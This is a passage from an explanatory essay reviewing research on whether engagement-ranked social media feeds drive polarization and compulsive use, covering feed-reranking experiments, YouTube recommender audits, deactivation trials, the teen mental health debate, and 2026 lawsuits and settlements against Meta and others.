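In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered only how many hostile political posts people saw on X, whereas a chronological feed alters many things at once. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

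The researchers used a browser extension that reordered each person's feed as it loaded, so they didn't need X's cooperation. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6 percent of what participants normally saw.

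The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political posts. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes during the first three. There were two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
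| Change in warmth toward the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-run trend in Americans' feelings toward the other party. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but these emotional effects had faded by the final survey.

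Warmth changed by about the same amount in both experiments, which is a little puzzling because the extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day in one and added only 11 in the other. The added posts all took the reader's own side, and such posts may do more to cool people toward their opponents. Or perhaps the first few hostile posts of the day matter most. But the confidence intervals are so wide that one true effect could be several times as large as the other.

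This experiment shows that the posts a feed selects can change how people feel about the other party, at least for a week. It doesn't show that ranking by engagement selects the harmful posts. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts as a whole got more than nonpolitical ones. Hiding hostile posts had no significant effect on likes, reposts, visits or time spent. On this evidence, a ranker might increase hostility mostly by favoring political posts in general.

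However, the researchers could measure engagement only on posts that X had already chosen to show. If X shows every post whose predicted engagement is above some cutoff, and hostile posts pass it more often, the hostile and civil posts that people see could have similar engagement even though the ranker favors hostility. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter suggests something like this, since the political tweets that the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed.

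The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same method for much longer. Its organizers invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms, and a panel of experts judged the entries. The organizers then tested three entries and two of their own algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample was 9,386 people in the United States who used the sites on a desktop computer.

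| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
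| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 SD |

Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the thermometer narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because people felt warmer toward the other party and partly because they felt cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues equate this to undoing about two and a half years of rising polarization, but that comparison makes a very small change sound larger than it is.

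The evidence for this effect is also fairly weak on its own. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If none of the effects were real and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect.

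The new algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy toward the other party or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the sites, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News was one of the two algorithms behind this decline, even though it reduced polarization as much as any of the others. People may not enjoy getting more news.

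These results don't really contradict the Meta studies. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that the smallest effect on affective polarization they could reliably detect was 0.019 standard deviations, not far below the 0.027 the Challenge found. Both projects suggest that changing one person's feed for a few months moves polarization by a few hundredths of a standard deviation at most. Also, four of the Challenge's five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization, unlike a chronological feed.

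### Turning the ranking on

The Meta participants had used ranked feeds for years before the researchers removed the ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied people who switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one. X users could choose either feed in 2023, and about a quarter of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

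Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative than those who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions on policy and current events. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

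Turning the ranking off had no such effect. People who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed moved only 0.017 standard deviations on the index, in the conservative direction. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by whom people follow:

1. X's ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 percent fewer posts by news organizations. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common than in the chronological feed, compared with 3 percent for liberal posts.
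2. Some people who were new to the ranked feed began following the conservative accounts they found there. By the end, 11.7 percent of them followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the study's list, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.
3. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. So when someone turns the ranking off, the accounts they found through it stay in the feed.

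The researchers checked the last step by looking at each person's chronological feed at the end of the study. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

If this is right, removing the ranking from people who have used it for years is a poor way to measure what the ranking did to them. A null result like the Meta study's could mean either that ranking has no political effect or that it had its effect long ago.

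The explanation is plausible but not certain. The result for turning the ranking on comes from 1,206 people who had all chosen to avoid X's default feed. They may have been unusual in ways that made them react differently, and reweighting the data by age, education and similar traits can't rule this out. The data on what people saw at the end came from only 599 participants, and the data on which accounts they followed came from 2,387.

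The change was also in people's opinions, but neither switch had a significant effect on a measure that combined affective polarization with party loyalty. A feed can shift people's views in one direction without making them dislike the other party more. In this experiment, the ranking mostly changed the views of people who already leaned right or had no party, so over a longer time it might widen the policy gap between the parties.

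### The YouTube rabbit hole

Much of the popular case against recommenders is about YouTube. In the "rabbit hole" story, someone watches a mildly political video and the recommender suggests a slightly more extreme one, and so on until the viewer is watching white nationalists. This story combines the claim that YouTube recommends more extreme videos than the viewer would have found alone with the claim that watching them changes the viewer's mind.

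*Auditing radicalization pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2020), an influential early audit, traced recommendations between milder channels and more extreme ones, up to the far-right "alt-right". It also found that people who commented on the milder channels often went on to comment on the more extreme ones. But the study didn't include personalized recommendations, and people may move to more extreme channels because they are looking for more of the same, whatever YouTube suggests. Many similar studies followed, mainly because YouTube then gave outsiders the data they needed, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025).

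Separating the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices requires knowing what the viewer would have watched anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used pairs of automated accounts that first watched the same videos as a real person. One account then kept copying the person, while the other followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the account that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, especially when the person was a heavy viewer of partisan content. The more partisan viewing therefore came from the viewers' own choices rather than from the recommender.

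*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) studied real viewers in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels, and rarely followed the recommendations they did see.

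On the second claim, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and slanted the recommendations to imitate a rabbit hole. The slant had little effect on participants' policy views. But a single session on an imitation site is a weak test of what months on the real one would do, and Stray and colleagues warn that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones.

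The rabbit hole is therefore a poor description of YouTube since about 2020. It is harder to say whether it was accurate earlier. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to promote fewer borderline videos, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be why they found so little evidence of rabbit holes. The Brookings commentary's statement about controversy and misinformation could be true of the system before 2019, but no experiment of this quality covers those years. If the change worked, it is also an example of a company noticing and correcting a bad result.

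### Effects that individual-level trials miss

Nearly all of these experiments compare individual people assigned to different feeds. This works well for measuring a feed's effect on one person while everyone else's feed stays the same, but critics of ranked feeds are usually worried about what happened when billions of people got them.

*Friends.* In the Meta study, people with chronological feeds still had friends with ranked feeds. If ranking made those friends angrier, they brought the anger to the comments, and to dinner. Suppose that changing one person's feed changes their hostility by *d*, and that people also take on a fraction *s* of any change in their friends' average hostility. A small trial measures only *d*, because the friends don't change. If the whole platform changes, the total effect *D* satisfies

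D = d + sD, so D = d / (1 − s)

If *s* is 0.5, the effect on the whole platform is twice what the trial measures. For it to be ten times as large, people would have to take on 90 percent of any change in their friends, which seems high. Influence between friends can therefore make a small effect somewhat larger, but probably not much larger on its own.

Politicians, journalists and ordinary users write posts that they expect the ranker to favor. Users assigned to a chronological feed in an experiment still see those posts, just in a different order. If ranking has made a newspaper's headlines angrier, both groups read the angrier headlines, so no experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds can measure the change. This could be the largest effect of ranking.

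Giving everyone a chronological feed could help or hurt. The best way to get attention would be to post constantly, which would favor people with a lot of free time, even if they had little to say. In the Meta experiment, the chronological feed increased the amount of untrustworthy content people saw, which suggests that removing ranking would cause problems of its own.

*Early exposure.* Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, objected that by the fall of 2020 thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Gauthier and colleagues later proposed much the same mechanism for X. Nyhan and colleagues agree that their design can't capture the effects of years of earlier use. They found no sign that the effects differed by how long people had been on Facebook, but few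 people in 2020 were new to the site.

People in the chronological group spent less time on Facebook and, Iyer reports, more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by engagement. The experiment therefore partly compared one engagement-ranked feed with another.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham notes that the effect of a changed feed in the Meta experiments was below 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. But the experiments changed individual people's feeds for only about a month and a half before the survey, cut their exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 percent, and took place after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure.

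Multiplying 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives at most 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between about a quarter and a half of the growth. Cunningham also writes that the results are consistent with social media causing all of the growth. That would require a multiplier of about 37, well above his own guess, though he doesn't claim the guess is very precise.

He nevertheless doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan talk. His last reason is that other countries haven't seen a similar increase, but Stray and colleagues cite research showing long-term increases elsewhere too.

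These arguments are about social media as a whole, and ranking is only part of it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment before the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to lower support for Trump, though the effect missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Deactivation removes the groups, arguments and friends' posts along with the ranking, so leaving a purely chronological Facebook could have had the same effects.

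### The objective, the supply of posts and the owner

For the argument about powerful optimizers, it matters whether any political effect comes from optimizing engagement, from what people post and whom they follow, or from an owner who wants the feed to favor certain views. In the last case, the owner gets the intended result, so the effect has little to do with imperfect objectives.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and Milli's audit and Gauthier's experiment both took place the following year. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalyzed Milli's data to see which accounts gained from the ranking. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these people and in the ranked feeds of 179, far ahead of any other account. Right-leaning accounts generally reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological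 one, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer, whatever the reader's politics.

This advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account, its type of verification, and how it posted, including how agitating its posts were. They conclude that the algorithm may have favored these accounts for their behavior and connections rather than their politics.

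The finding doesn't rule out the engagement objective as a cause, because critics expect such an objective to reward agitating posts, and controlling for those posts removes part of the effect that worries them. Musk's attention is also hard to interpret. A reply from one of the most followed people on the site reflects the owner's taste, but it also brings an account engagement that any ranker would detect. The tilt also predates Musk's purchase of Twitter. Before the sale, the company's own researchers and outside academics compared ranked and chronological feeds among about two million users and found that ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources.

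The supply of posts also plays a part, because people sort themselves by politics without much help from the recommender, as they do on YouTube. Efstratiou and colleagues cite another study, in which Twitter bots that ignored the site's suggestions of whom to follow ended up with more politically uniform networks than bots that accepted them. In Efstratiou's own data, people of the same party had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their ranked ones.

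A cleaner test of the objective would change only the weights and keep the users, available posts and owner's rules the same. The Bluesky experiment described earlier comes close, but its reported results cover what people saw and how much they liked it, not their attitudes toward the parties.

One of Gauthier's findings shows why such a test would be useful. Conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4 percent in their chronological feeds. This could be because the owner wanted to spread conservative views, or because the ranking formula gives replies a heavy weight and Democrats reply to conservative posts to argue with them, as Epstein and colleagues' small sample suggests. Lowering only the weight on replies for a random group of users would help show which explanation is right.

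## Do engagement-ranked feeds cause compulsive use and harm?

Compulsive use is a more direct test of engagement ranking than polarization, because platforms tune their feeds partly to make visits longer. In the Meta election trials, people with ranked feeds spent more time on Facebook and Instagram. The extra time is harmful only if people didn't want it or gave up something better for it. Notifications, autoplay, infinite scroll, and having friends on the same app also hold people's attention.

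### What "addicted" can mean

People use the word for at least four different things:

- *Heavy use* is a lot of time spent. Phones can log it accurately, but people's own estimates are poor. Parry and colleagues (2021), who pooled studies comparing the two, found a correlation of only 0.38.
- *Regretted use* is time that people would rather have spent on something else. Researchers ask how much people would like to use an app, or offer them a way to limit themselves and see whether they take it.
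- *Habit* means that using an app today makes someone want it more tomorrow. To test for it, researchers pay people to cut down, stop paying, and check whether use stays lower.
- *Clinical addiction* means losing control over use and continuing despite serious damage to sleep, work or relationships. Diagnosing it takes an interview, but most studies rely on questionnaires. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, for example, has six questions on matters such as preoccupation, withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down.

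A football fan may watch clips for three hours a day without regret, while someone who spends ten minutes on Instagram in bed may regret it every night. The two main diagnostic manuals, from the American Psychiatric Association and the World Health Organization, list gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

Estimates of how many people have a serious problem depend heavily on the definition. In a survey of about 20,000 American users that Facebook researchers published in 2019, 3.1 percent reported both serious problems from using Facebook and difficulty controlling their use. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that other research inside the company had found that about one in eight users said compulsive use affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. On a service with 3 billion users, even the lower rate would mean more than 90 million people.

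### Paying people to cut down

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for habit and regretted use in the same experiment. In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install a tracking app on their Android phones. The app recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged about two and a half hours a day. The paper calls all of this social media use, although the browser time includes unrelated activity such as looking up recipes.

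For three weeks, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the apps. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. If they had used the apps purely for enjoyment, they would have returned to their old level immediately, so the persistence suggests habit. If the effect kept fading at the same rate, the reductions after the payments stopped would add up to nearly as much as the reduction during the payments.

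Another randomly chosen group got no money for cutting down, but could set a daily limit on each app that took effect the next day. Someone with perfect self-control would have no use for this, since they could close Instagram when they had seen enough. Most of the group set limits anyway, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model of a user who gives in to temptations they would have rejected the day before. By a rough calculation, if a price of $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes and limits reduce it by 22, the temptation that people wanted to block is worth about $1 an hour. The model also includes two things that the limits don't fully capture: people seem partly unaware of the problem, since they underestimated their future use of the apps, and habit turns today's unwanted use into more use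 later. With these included, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or about 47 minutes a day for the average participant.

The 31 percent, unlike the measured 16 percent, depends on the model being right. Both figures come from volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, when many people had little else to do. But participants also reported being less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Gentzkow works. They would probably welcome these changes.

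In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute about one-third of social media use to addiction. By this they mean habit combined with poor self-control, which is common in people who have no clinical disorder. If they are right, the other two-thirds has some other cause, and most of that may be time people are content to spend.

### Leaving for a few weeks

Researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts to find out whether they are better off without an app. The 2018 Facebook experiment that reduced political polarization also measured well-being. Four weeks without Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it watching television alone and some of it with friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index.

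The larger test, part of the partnership between Meta and outside academics, included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and ran before the 2020 US election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid one group to leave for six weeks and a control group to leave for only the first week (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025). An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who left Facebook for all six weeks would feel better than a random person from the control group about 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if leaving had no effect.

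Even this small improvement may be partly an expectation effect. There is no placebo for quitting Facebook, and people who have heard for years that social media makes them miserable may report feeling better because they expect to. Quitting in the weeks before a bitter election may also have helped more than quitting at another time would. But people who left one app could spend the time on another with a similar feed, which would make the measured improvement smaller than the benefit of leaving all such feeds.

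The average may also hide a lot of variation. The study would find an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations if everyone felt very slightly better, or if 6 percent of people improved by a full standard deviation, which is a large change, and nobody else changed. Exploratory analysis suggests that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect mainly from women under 25. That pattern needs to be tested on new data, because comparing many groups tends to turn up a few differences by chance.

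### Users who wish the app didn't exist

These experiments measure what happens when one person leaves a platform and everyone else stays. Someone who quits alone misses jokes, gossip and invitations, so they may keep their account even if they would be glad to see the platform disappear for everyone.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this among American college students, with real money at stake. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while others kept theirs. Then they asked students to value a deactivation that included the other students at their college. In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues gave these averages for users:

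| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

By the usual economic measure, TikTok is worth $59 to its average user for those four weeks. But if the alternative is a campus where no one has TikTok, it is worth −$28. Most of the $59 reflects the value of not being left out while others use the app.

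This weakens the case for using retention as a check on engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit at least shows that the user gets something from the app, but in a collective trap it shows only that using the app is better than being the one person who doesn't. A company's daily user count could therefore rise even if most of those users would prefer that the product didn't exist.

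However, the students were valuing a whole platform, and a chronological Instagram that everyone used could trap people in the same way. They also had to imagine a situation none of them had experienced. The finding doesn't depend on poor self-control either, since a perfectly disciplined student would still have a reason to stay.

### The dispute about teenagers

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review for *Nature* that hundreds of researchers, including her, had searched for effects that large and found associations that were small, inconsistent or absent. Odgers also thinks the causation may often run the other way, with troubled teenagers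 spending more time online.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. That equals a correlation of about 0.06 (√0.004), so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.06 standard deviations lower. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same surveys and found much stronger links when they looked only at girls' social media use, leaving out television and other screens. That seems reasonable if the question is about social media. Neither analysis can show whether the apps made anyone unhappy.

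Studies that follow the same children over several years also disagree. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms didn't predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

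How teenagers use the apps may matter more than how long they spend on them. Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured addictive use in 4,285 American children by asking, for example, whether they had tried to cut down and failed. Those whose addictive use was high or rising had roughly two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior, whereas total screen time at the start of the study predicted neither. This link is a serious warning sign, but it doesn't establish that addictive use causes the harm, since children who are already struggling may also find it harder to put the phone down. Moderate use may not be a problem at all. Scientific American cites evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it.

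Randomized trials with teenagers are scarce and mostly small. In a Danish trial with 89 families and 181 children, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) had half the families cut their recreational screen time to three hours a week or less. After two weeks, these children's emotional and behavioral difficulties had fallen by about half a standard deviation compared with those of children in the other families, a far larger effect than in the adult deactivation studies. However, the parents who filled in the questionnaires knew which group they were in, and the families gave up almost all leisure screen time, including television and games.

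Haidt's supporters fairly object that trials like these can't measure what happens when a whole class of 13-year-olds moves its social life online. A girl who gives up Instagram alone may feel lonelier, even if she would be happier in a school where nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues' results make this more plausible, though their participants were older. To test it, researchers have to randomize whole groups of friends. Orben, Lewer and colleagues designed such a trial, which limits social media for entire school year groups in Bradford, England.

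The evidence does not support a large average effect of time spent on social media. It is much less reassuring about the minority who have lost control of their use, and there is little evidence on what would happen if a teenager and all their friends quit together.

### How much of this is ranking?

Deactivating an app removes much more than its ranking, and some of the harm would probably occur without a ranked feed. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no News Feed for nearly all of that period, and students looked at one another's profile pages instead. The researchers think the main cause was unfavorable comparison with other students.

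Only a few trials have changed the ranking and left the rest of the app alone. One was the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being. A null result like this is weak evidence that ranking is harmless, because the expected effect is so small. If giving up Facebook entirely improves people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and the benefit is proportional to the time saved, then cutting time by 20 percent, as chronological feeds did on Facebook in 2020, would improve it by 0.012 standard deviations. A simple trial with two equal groups would need about 220,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that.

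The calculation assumes that every minute does the same harm, so it may understate or overstate the harm from ranking. The minutes that ranking adds could be the most harmful, if they come late at night when the user wanted to stop. Or ranking could make the other minutes better by putting a close friend's news at the top. In Milli and colleagues' audit, ranked tweets made people feel slightly happier as well as angrier, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

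It is also unclear how much of the time that ranking adds is time people regret. The Facebook trial implies that about a fifth of the time people spent there depended on the ranking, and *Digital Addiction* attributes 31 percent of use to self-control problems. These could be mostly the same minutes or mostly different ones. Researchers could test this by giving the paper's limit-setting tool to people with ranked feeds and people with chronological ones. If ranking works largely by temptation, those with ranked feeds should set stricter limits relative to their usual use.

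That experiment would be especially useful with teenagers. The public argument centers on them, but they are the age group with the least evidence about ranking itself, because the ranking trials recruited adults.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have had to decide about harm without waiting for such experiments. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she became addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the seven-week trial. Scientific American describes the trial as a bellwether, a test case that could affect how similar lawsuits turn out.

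The jury awarded $3 million to compensate Kaley and another $3 million to punish the companies. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Meta must pay 70 percent, or $4.2 million, which leaves $1.8 million for YouTube. According to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), the lawsuit alleged that the companies had failed to warn of risks that led to addiction.

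In June, a judge refused the companies' requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and to hold a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

The jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Under California law, a substantial factor has to be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The jurors also needed only to think it more likely than not. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. The verdict is compatible with the first claim, since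 a substantial factor can be one of many.

A finding about one person is also different from a finding about a population. Suppose that 20 percent of teenagers become depressed without heavy social media use and 25 percent with it. One in five of the depressed heavy users would be depressed because of the apps, but we couldn't tell from the statistics alone which ones. A jury can look at a single life in detail and may judge it correctly, but its verdict doesn't show whether the real increase is 5 percentage points or 0.5, and the plaintiffs in test cases aren't a random sample of users.

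The verdict is even less informative about ranking. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers have focused on product design. According to Scientific American, the features the jury found negligent included infinite scroll and autoplay. Both would work with a chronological feed, although an endless page is presumably harder to leave if the next post is well chosen to hold your attention.

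### What the companies knew

Internal documents have probably damaged the companies more than scientific research has. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published a slide in which Instagram's researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The figure is based on what girls believed about Instagram's effect on them, so it is evidence that the company had been warned, but much weaker evidence of the size of the harm.

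Meta had also run a study that was closer to an experiment. According to court filings from November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the plaintiffs accused it of burying the evidence. Meta replied that the method was flawed because participants' expectations could have produced the result. The objection is legitimate and applies equally to the published deactivation studies, but a company that took the question seriously could have run a better study.

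TikTok introduced a prompt for teenagers that appeared after an hour of use and took only a moment to dismiss. Company documents that NPR obtained in 2024 show that their average daily use then fell only slightly, from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4 percent. Among the adults in *Digital Addiction* who chose their own limits, use fell by 16 percent.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) also reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending Meta's record when the case ended. The jury therefore never weighed the two accounts.

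### Settlements and European action

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in damages over child safety (TheWrap, *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*). In August, a court there ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026). The jury's case was about children's safety on the platforms more broadly, so its verdict is weak evidence about compulsive scrolling.

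Meta's settlement with the states on August 26 ended the trial at which Béjar testified. The $18 billion total includes a separate agreement with Texas. Of the $17.1 billion in the main agreement, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and the rest depends on whether its competitors adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026)). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that some observers doubt the terms would survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court imposed them.

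*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the changes for users under 18. They include a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. These users will also get no notifications during school hours and see no like counts. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The only listed change that directly concerns ranking lets teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalized.

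Meta wants TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another" (Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026)). The company has an interest in slowing its competitors, but its argument fits the evidence on substitution and collective traps. An independent auditor will assess how well the measures work, and would learn much more if Meta introduced the limits at a random half of schools a few months before the others.

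Later cases have ended in settlements, without findings. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended when Snap settled on November 2 (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

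European regulators have addressed ranking more directly. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and suggested that TikTok would have to change the recommender as well as add effective breaks. TikTok rejected the finding. To establish a breach, the Commission has to show that the company didn't properly assess the risk or do enough about it, not that the design made any particular person ill. Such a failure is much easier to prove than the effect of a ranking formula on a teenager's mental health.

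## What happened when platforms changed the objective?

Companies have several times changed what their feeds optimize, usually after noticing that the old measure rewarded something they didn't want. To distinguish a specification failure from a conflict of interest, it helps to know how each change affected the company's own results and whether the company kept it. Most of the evidence, however, comes from the companies themselves.

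### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

YouTube's 2012 switch from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time reduced clicks at first but raised retention. In its post about the switch, which Cunningham quotes, the company gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of what ranking by clicks had rewarded.

Watch time had a less obvious fault, since people sometimes finish a video and then have a low opinion of it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two of YouTube's responses. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with academics and staff from seven large platforms and lists the public evidence as of February 2024.

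In one response, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would have made this change look like a mistake.

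YouTube also began asking viewers what they thought of particular videos. It trained a model on their responses to predict how other viewers would have answered, and used these predictions alongside predicted engagement to rank videos. Nearly everyone picks 4 or 5 on an ordinary five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

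### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

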